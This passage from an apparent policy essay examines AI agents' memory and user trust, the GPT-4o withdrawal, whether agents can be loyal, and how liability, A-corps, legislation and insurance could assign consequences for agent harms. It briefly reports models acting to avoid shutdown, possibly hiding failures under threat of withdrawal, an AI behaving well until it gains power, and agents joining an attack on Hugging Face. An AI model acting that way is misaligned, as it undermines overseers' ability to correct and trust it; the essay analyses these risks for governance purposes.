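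Forgetting can do lasting damage to an agent's relationship with a user. A participant in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) recalled that InteLLA, a conversational agent, once forgot their cat's name and asked the same questions again. From then on, the participant gave up on building a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. This is one person's account, but it describes a change from one kind of trust to another, since the participant still relied on InteLLA to provide conversation.

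Memory makes trust in an agent more warranted only where the remembered facts bear on the task. Remembering the name of a user's cat, for example, is no evidence that the agent will pay the right supplier. But the friendliness that memory creates can increase trust on unrelated tasks, much as beliefs about accuracy carried over from one task to another in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

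Memory can also hide an update. If the furniture maker moves the purchasing agent to a new model version and keeps its memory file, the agent will still mention last month's deadline and use the tone Maria likes. It will seem to her like the same colleague, even though its errors have moved to invoices she does not check. None of these studies tested a new model with an old memory, though this combination is common when owners upgrade agents that have memories. A notice of the new version where Maria types her requests would at least warn her.

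*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) argues that users can rely on an agent to the right degree only if they can anticipate what it will recall, when it will ask, and when it will keep something private. Its design records where each memory came from and the reason for any deletion. These records would help Maria understand why the agent forgot something, but not whether it reads invoices correctly.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

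The largest case of people trusting something the provider could replace involved GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model mid-conversation on sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

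Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The product, website and company were the same as the week before, but these users still felt they were dealing with someone else.

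It is less clear what they missed, since several sets of weights had shared the name GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two reasons. Trust or the continuity of a relationship was cited in 37 per cent, the model's style or the quality of its replies in 31 per cent, and the lack of an equivalent in 28 per cent. Only 11 per cent cited personalised help or a shared history. A recognisable manner therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as memory, although the categories overlap, and most posts about shared history also mentioned trust.

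Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post, so neither shows how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged nearly ten posts each.

Not everyone who loses an AI companion sees it as tied to one provider. Lai describes Jaime Banks's study of the closure of the companion app Soulmate, in which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service. But switching to another model or service was the main subject of only 2 per cent of the #keep4o posts that Wu could classify.

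Users had grown attached to a persona, and in their complaints they held OpenAI accountable for removing it. The company's response, and whether users could trust it, was the most common theme in Wu's data, at 15 per cent of posts. In Lai's data, posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about rights (28 per cent against 15 per cent), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

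Users' attachment to GPT-4o could be real without being warranted. Some users said that it had comforted them when nobody else did. But OpenAI had already withdrawn one update because it flattered people, and the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, public opposition to retiring a model is weak evidence that it served its users well.

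### Is anyone there to be loyal?

Nie and colleagues, who designed the Synergy agent, argue that an agent needs a continuous identity before relationships with it can form. Without one, they write, "every counterpart is a stranger", and whatever an agent and its user have built up disappears when the session ends. They point to studies in which people grieved for agents they had used for a long time and treated a consistent identity as an unwritten contract. Their best argument is that an agent that keeps its memory can learn how a particular person likes to work and can be reminded of what it promised. The user can then find out over months whether it does what it says, which she could not do with an agent that starts afresh each morning.

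Others accept all this but deny that the result is trust. We rely on a shelf to hold our books, and if it breaks we are annoyed but don't feel betrayed. When we trust a colleague, we expect her to consider our interests even when it would suit her not to. On this view, a discarded instance has no later chance to do that, and its successor never made the promises in its memory file. People can therefore only rely on the system, and trust or distrust the company that runs it. The #keep4o protests seem to confirm this, since the protesters who felt betrayed blamed OpenAI.

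The designers can reasonably reply that trust has never required an unchanging set of parts. People trust a medical practice whose doctors come and go, and a firm honours contracts signed by staff who have since retired. Likewise, a persona with its memory file could make a promise that its instances carry out. Lai also draws on Morton, who holds that an exchange between a person and a language model has real social effects whether or not the model understands anything. If people confide in an agent and change their plans because of what it says, it seems odd to describe them as merely relying on it, as they would on a shelf.

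But a firm keeps its old promises partly because its owners lose money or customers if it breaks them, and a persona has no such stake. Whoever controls the memory file, the instructions and the choice of model also decides whether the persona keeps its promises, and can change whose interests it serves while it still sounds the same. An agent can take a user's side against its owner, as a good account manager sometimes does for a client, but only as long as the owner allows it.

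This is the stronger argument when the owner and the user are different people with different interests. It is weaker for someone who runs an openly available model on her own computer and keeps the memory file herself, since no company can replace the model or rewrite its memories. But she can still rewrite them herself, so the agent still cannot decide for itself whether to be loyal.

Most people will deal with agents that belong to someone else. If a timber supplier's sales agent remembers that Maria's daughter had exams this week and asks how they went, Maria may well enjoy the conversation and mention that her firm is running short of oak. The supplier decides how the agent uses that information.

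## Who bears the consequences when the agent cannot?

If the timber supplier's agent repeats Maria's remark about oak to a rival furniture maker and her firm loses an order because of it, the firm cannot recover the money from the instance she spoke to, which owned nothing and has ended. The firm can claim against the supplier instead, and that may be all it needs. Whether such a claim is always enough depends on what a penalty is meant to achieve.

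### What penalties do

A penalty can compensate the victim, deter people from doing the same thing again, correct whatever caused the harm, or express blame. A bookkeeper who steals may have to repay the money, lose her licence and hear a judge condemn what she did, so one person bears all the consequences. When an AI agent causes the harm, the penalties that serve these four purposes fall on different parties.

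| Bearer | Compensate | Deter | Correct | Express blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | It owns nothing | Only if it foresees the penalty during its run and has a goal that the penalty would frustrate | Someone can stop it, but the next instance will probably act alike | It ends before anyone reaches a verdict |
| Model version | It owns nothing | No loss to it that anyone can demonstrate | The developer can retrain or withdraw it, for every user at once | Critics can call it unsafe, which mainly warns its users |
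| Owner | Yes, while it can pay | Yes, if care costs less than the penalty | It can change its own agent's instructions, permissions and checks | Yes |
| Developer | Yes, while it can pay | Yes, for faults it could have found | It can retrain the model or add safeguards | Yes, if it was careless |

Correcting a model version also affects users it never harmed. Suppose one version runs purchasing agents at 10,000 firms, and each month its mistakes cost ten of them €1,840 each. If testing a replacement costs each firm €200, withdrawing the version costs €2 million and prevents €18,400 of losses a month, so it takes about nine years to pay for itself. A payment tool that rejects any account number missing from the supplier's file would be far cheaper. But if a version breaks into other companies' computers, preventing a single incident might justify the cost to everyone else.

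It is also unclear whether withdrawal punishes the version. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Threatening a model with withdrawal might therefore encourage it to hide its failures.

Blame is the hardest function to assign. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) summarises the case against treating AI systems as legal persons: they have no assets, nobody can imprison them, and their owners would bear any fine. Convicting the owner or developer usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal experts at a Washington panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, although recklessness is enough under some statutes. A victim could thus receive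 full compensation for an act that would be a crime if a person had done it, without anyone being guilty.

### Answering as an owner or as an employer

Under current US law, an AI system is property, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). It has no legal duties and cannot be liable, so a court has to look for a person or company behind it. The simplest approach is to give every agent a named human owner who answers for what it does, as SC Media's columnist recommends.

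Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how three members of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They compare New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, to a Pomeranian, a low-risk animal whose owner must put things right. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Openly available models that thousands of developers have copied and modified are more like foxes. Medieval law tolerated foxes but sought to eliminate wolves, which were dangerous and had no owner.

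The comparison with animals is practical because a court can make a dog's owner pay without deciding whether the dog did wrong. Some modern law applies the same idea to dangerous activities such as running a nuclear power plant. Under this rule, called strict liability, a company must pay for the harm even if it took care and did not know of the danger. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, argues that states could apply strict liability to AI companies, as lawmakers once did to early aviation.

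Under employer's liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong. It therefore does not cover AI agents, which have no legal duties to breach, although it seems a natural model for them.

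O'Keefe describes two ways around this. Under what he calls the fictive approach, a court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Under the actual approach, which he prefers, the law imposes duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. He prefers it mainly because agents increasingly do things no human could do, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and a judge would struggle to imagine a human counterpart. The fictive approach would also have trouble with a law written only for AI agents, because no human could break it.

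The fictive approach seems adequate for ordinary office work, because a judge can easily ask whether a careful clerk would have done what the purchasing agent did. It would be much harder to find a human equivalent for the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. In both examples, the choice between employer's liability and strict liability also affects who pays.

| What the furniture maker's agent did | Employer's liability | Strict liability |
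|---|---|---|
| Sent a supplier's confidential drawings to an impostor who would have fooled any careful clerk | The firm does not pay, because there was no wrong | The firm pays |
| Sent them to an impostor whom a careful clerk would have noticed | The firm pays, if the law can treat the agent's mistake as a wrong | The firm pays |
| Broke into the supplier's computer to look for a lower price | The firm pays only if the court counts this as part of the agent's work | The firm pays |

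Strict liability leaves the court fewer questions to decide, but it makes even careful owners pay. Holding careful owners liable is easier to defend for agents that can do great damage than for one that sends drawings.

### When several companies' agents are involved

Both rules assume that the victim can find the owner whose agent caused the harm. Suppose the furniture maker's agent arranges to ship chairs to a hotel. It chooses a freight company's agent, which chooses a third company's agent to complete the customs form. The form is wrong, so the chairs get stuck at the border and the hotel loses €90,000.

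The hotel at least has a contract with the furniture maker and can claim under it. The furniture maker then has to recover its money from the others, and a stranger harmed by such a chain may have no contract with anyone. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, explains why existing rules fit badly:

- Employer's liability depends on somebody having authorised the worker, but nobody at the furniture maker chose the customs agent or may even have known about it.
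- Product liability has rules for companies that supply parts, but these assume that an assembler chose the parts in advance. Here one agent chose another while the work was under way.
- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable for one harm, but the victim needs evidence of what each contributed, and most such systems do not record what passes between agents.

This argument rests on doctrine rather than decided cases, but the last difficulty has already come up in the attempts to find the decisive step in a failed run.

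Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a record of every handover between agents and to decide how companies should share liability. The liability rule matters most when one of the companies cannot pay. Suppose a court attributes 20 per cent of a hotel's €90,000 loss to the furniture maker, 30 per cent to the freight company and 50 per cent to the customs company, which is bankrupt. Under proportional liability, the hotel recovers only €45,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full €90,000 from either of the other two. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise, which would give that developer a good reason to keep records.

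Contracts can move the loss again. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one of the largest AI providers now has terms that make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A furniture maker that accepts such terms may have to bear the whole cost of paying the hotel, even if the fault lay in the model's weights.

### Blaming the nearest person

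Something similar can happen to employees. If the furniture maker names Maria as the owner of its purchasing agent, she may have to answer for payments she could not realistically check. An agent that prepares 600 payments a day leaves a full-time reviewer 48 seconds for each. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, a human with little control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

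*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for nearly the opposite danger, in which rules describe agents as deciding or understanding things and so shift responsibility to the agent, against which nobody can enforce it. It recommends strict liability for the humans who configure agents, so that a firm cannot avoid responsibility by citing an agent's autonomy. This would help only if the firm were liable. If the employee who chose the settings were liable instead, that employee would become a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

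In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine leaves them little choice. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each one, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system blocked actions it considered unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

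Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had understood the crash less and had caused it to a lesser degree. The difference between having two options and having six was not significant. The restriction improved accuracy only when it left a single action, and so no meaningful choice. Participants could still reject everything, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

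These results concern how responsible people felt, not whether others would blame them, and the participants were not experienced drone supervisors. In the studies of expert advice described in the previous section, observers lost trust in a human who erred alongside an AI. Neither kind of study observed people who review the work of office agents. But if the only button Maria can press is "approve", she may well feel that the decision is not hers, while her employer's records show that she made it.

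Faas and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if her actions contributed to it and she understood the situation well enough. A firm can use these two conditions to check whether naming an owner is fair. Maria should be able to refuse a payment without penalty, see the invoice behind it, and have time to read it. The Linux contributor who signs an AI's patch meets both conditions better, since he can decide how much code to submit. Faas and colleagues also argue that reviewers who only appear to have a choice should not count as the human oversight the EU AI Act requires.

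### A company that agents run

Arbel and colleagues think that some harms will remain for which no human could fairly answer, and want the law to give the agents themselves something to lose. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. If the furniture maker's two proprietors used one for purchasing, it would work like this:

1. The proprietors register the company and put €50,000 into it. A public registry records them as its owners, and a change of ownership takes effect only when the registry records it.
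2. The registry publishes the company's identifying number and public key. The proprietors give an AI manager the matching private key, which acts as the company's certificate.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other instances. One may look up prices, and another may spend up to €100.
4. Suppliers and banks check each signature against the registry before dealing with an instance, and refuse anything that its token does not allow.
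5. The law treats every action signed with the company's credentials as the company's own. The company cannot escape liability by arguing that an instance exceeded its role.
6. A victim sues the company and collects from its assets. The proprietors can lose what they put in. They can lose more if they gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud, or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

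The company has legal duties, so a court would not have to decide whether an instance can commit a wrong. It would also have assets to lose and a public name that outlasts its instances. Arbel and colleagues expect the system to need legal force, because people hit by an agent's vehicle never chose to deal with the agent, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They propose requiring agents that take significant actions in public to present an A-corp's credentials, and requiring businesses to check them.

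So far, this mainly connects agents to human owners, which is the thin identity described earlier. The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would produce thick identity, meaning a lasting agent with coherent goals, without anyone having to work out which instances belong together. This claim rests on two mechanisms.

The first is incentives. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and the company holds both. If the manager gives broad powers to an instance with other goals, that instance may spend the company's money or expose it to a lawsuit. The manager will therefore share its key only with instances it is confident have the same goals, and give others tokens that grant narrow powers. In the earlier example of the two flight bookings, the Istanbul instance lets the Copenhagen one research only the ride to the airport. A fine would also reduce the manager's resources,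 so the manager has a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't value the law itself.

When managers misjudge, selection acts on their companies. Two instances with conflicting goals and full access to the same account will each hurry to spend the money until the company can no longer pay for computing power. The surviving companies will be those whose managers work towards the same goals.

### Would the agent care about the company's losses?

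The incentive argument works best for a manager with a lasting goal, such as keeping a warehouse stocked for years. An instance told to book one flight finishes long before any fine arrives. Even a warehouse manager may be a new instance each morning. Today's instance has a reason to protect next year's budget from a fine only if its goal is to keep the warehouse stocked, whoever does the work, rather than just to finish today's orders.

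Arbel and colleagues expect selection to favour instances that treat the company as themselves, because their companies will do better. But an instance that bankrupts its company does not learn from the failure. Any correction has to come from owners, who choose a different model, or developers, who train one. This selection rewards companies for making money, and for obeying the law only as far as authorities catch violations. If an illegal shortcut earns €10,000 and carries a €40,000 fine, but authorities detect it one time in five, the expected fine is €8,000, so companies that take the shortcut will on average do better than those that do not.

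The owners can also weaken the incentive. Arbel and colleagues concede that if an AI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner may withdraw the company's assets and close it. They suggest that owners might pay profitable AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. Otherwise, the manager may never get to use the money it is protecting.

Their online simulation, discussed earlier, included the legal penalties in the scenario given to models. A closer test would let successive instances run a company account and impose fines on it after the responsible instance had ended. If, given the same instructions, instances took fewer illegal shortcuts when the account was at risk than when it was not, the argument would be much stronger.

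Limited liability may reduce what human owners have at stake. Suppose an extra check would cost the owners €20,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a €400,000 accident from 10 to 2 per cent. If they had to pay for the whole accident, the check would save them an expected €32,000 a year and be worthwhile. If they could lose only the €50,000 in the company, it would save them an expected €4,000 and they would skip it. The company would need at least €250,000 before the check paid off. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners of underfunded companies pay, and can hold owners responsible for their own carelessness. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary, but they want limited liability at first to give people a reason to use A-corps.

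Arbel and colleagues answer three objections at length, including the charge that they treat AIs as people. In reply, they repeat that agents need not be conscious to respond to penalties. This is fair, but it leaves open how far into the future an agent's goals extend.

A second objection is that an AI might behave well until it controls enough resources to do serious harm, and that an A-corp would help it acquire them. Proponents of A-corps answer that the law could see and seize a company's assets, that a lawful route to wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps with an interest in trade would help stop a rogue one. But seizure comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Other A-corps are also a weak safeguard if they run on the same model version, because they may all go wrong together, as many agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

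The third objection is that A-corps would gradually accumulate wealth and power at humans' expense. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps or restrict them. The second point assumes that voters could still control companies that had grown very rich.

They also mention agents that escape liability by switching identities, and catastrophes that happen only once, but they don't fully address either. They respond to identity switching in a footnote, arguing that the cost of registering and funding a new company would discourage AIs from creating one for every instance. This cost works like the marketplace entry fee and would be no better at stopping a wealthy fraudster.

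Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to large markets and computing power. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that limited liability already encourages companies to take risks with other people's safety, and that software can make contracts for humans without being a legal person. It warns of "responsibility without retribution", where an entity pays but there is nobody to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that when an ordinary company fails to meet its obligations, the humans who control it can face consequences. An A-corp would have human owners but perhaps no human directors, so a court would have fewer people to ban or imprison.

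Argentina's government has already proposed something similar. On 29 May 2026 it sent its Congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that agents will enter those systems anyway, and that registration would let the law control them. They criticise the bill for requiring only that such companies declare their automation and carry the word "Automatizada" in their names. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but without a registry of keys and owners, a victim may not be able to tell whose agents they were.

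### What lawmakers and courts have done

Since 1 January 2026, according to Srinivasan, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no rule for dividing damages among companies in a chain, so each can still blame another company's agent. Srinivasan finds a similar gap in the EU AI Act, which assigns duties to providers and deployers but does not clearly cover an agent that calls on another provider's tool while it works.

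*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. The bill had not passed by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright.

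Existing US law offers several ways to hold companies liable in the meantime. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and an injury caused by that failure. At the October panel, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said the commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could also apply. Keith quotes him as saying, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." In a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, a court could ask whether OpenAI's staff isolated their test properly and responded to the warnings in time, without deciding whether the agents did wrong. The panel expected cases to be harder when several parties have modified an open model or when no human intended the harm.

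*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal grounds for holding the developer responsible. Product liability makes the developer pay for harm caused by a defective design, and unjust enrichment can make it give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. But the paper finds no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents.

The first court cases concern AI systems that produce text. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. The court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as Google's own business expression. If other courts applied this reasoning to actions, a firm would be liable for its agent's payment as its own act, and nobody would need to show that the agent had committed a wrong. But a ruling on search summaries falls well short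 of establishing that. DT Next's editorial also mentions American lawsuits over chatbots. In one, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University claims that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Those cases concern what a system told its user, and the user's own decision came between the text and the harm.

### Could insurance pay?

Even a clear liability rule doesn't compensate a victim if the liable company has no money. Insurance could, and the October panel discussed making it mandatory for catastrophic AI risks. The model was the Price-Anderson Act, a US law that requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, in return for a cap on their liability.

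An insurer would need to know how often agents fail. As calculated earlier, the purchasing agent's 3,000 clean invoices are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent if its errors are independent, or up to 2 per cent if they cluster. If a failure costs €2,000 on average, the expected loss could be as high as €2 per invoice in the first case and €40 in the second. An insurer that based its premium on €40 would find few customers, but if it used €2 it might go bankrupt. Each new model version would also make the insurer's existing data less relevant.

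The larger problem is that one trick can deceive every agent running on the same model version. An insurer can cover 500 human bookkeepers because few of them will be deceived in the same month. If it covered 500 firms whose agents ran on one version, it would have to hold enough money to pay all their losses at once or limit how many customers use the same version. Sharing losses among insurers, as the nuclear industry does, would help only if the insurers had not all covered agents running on that version.
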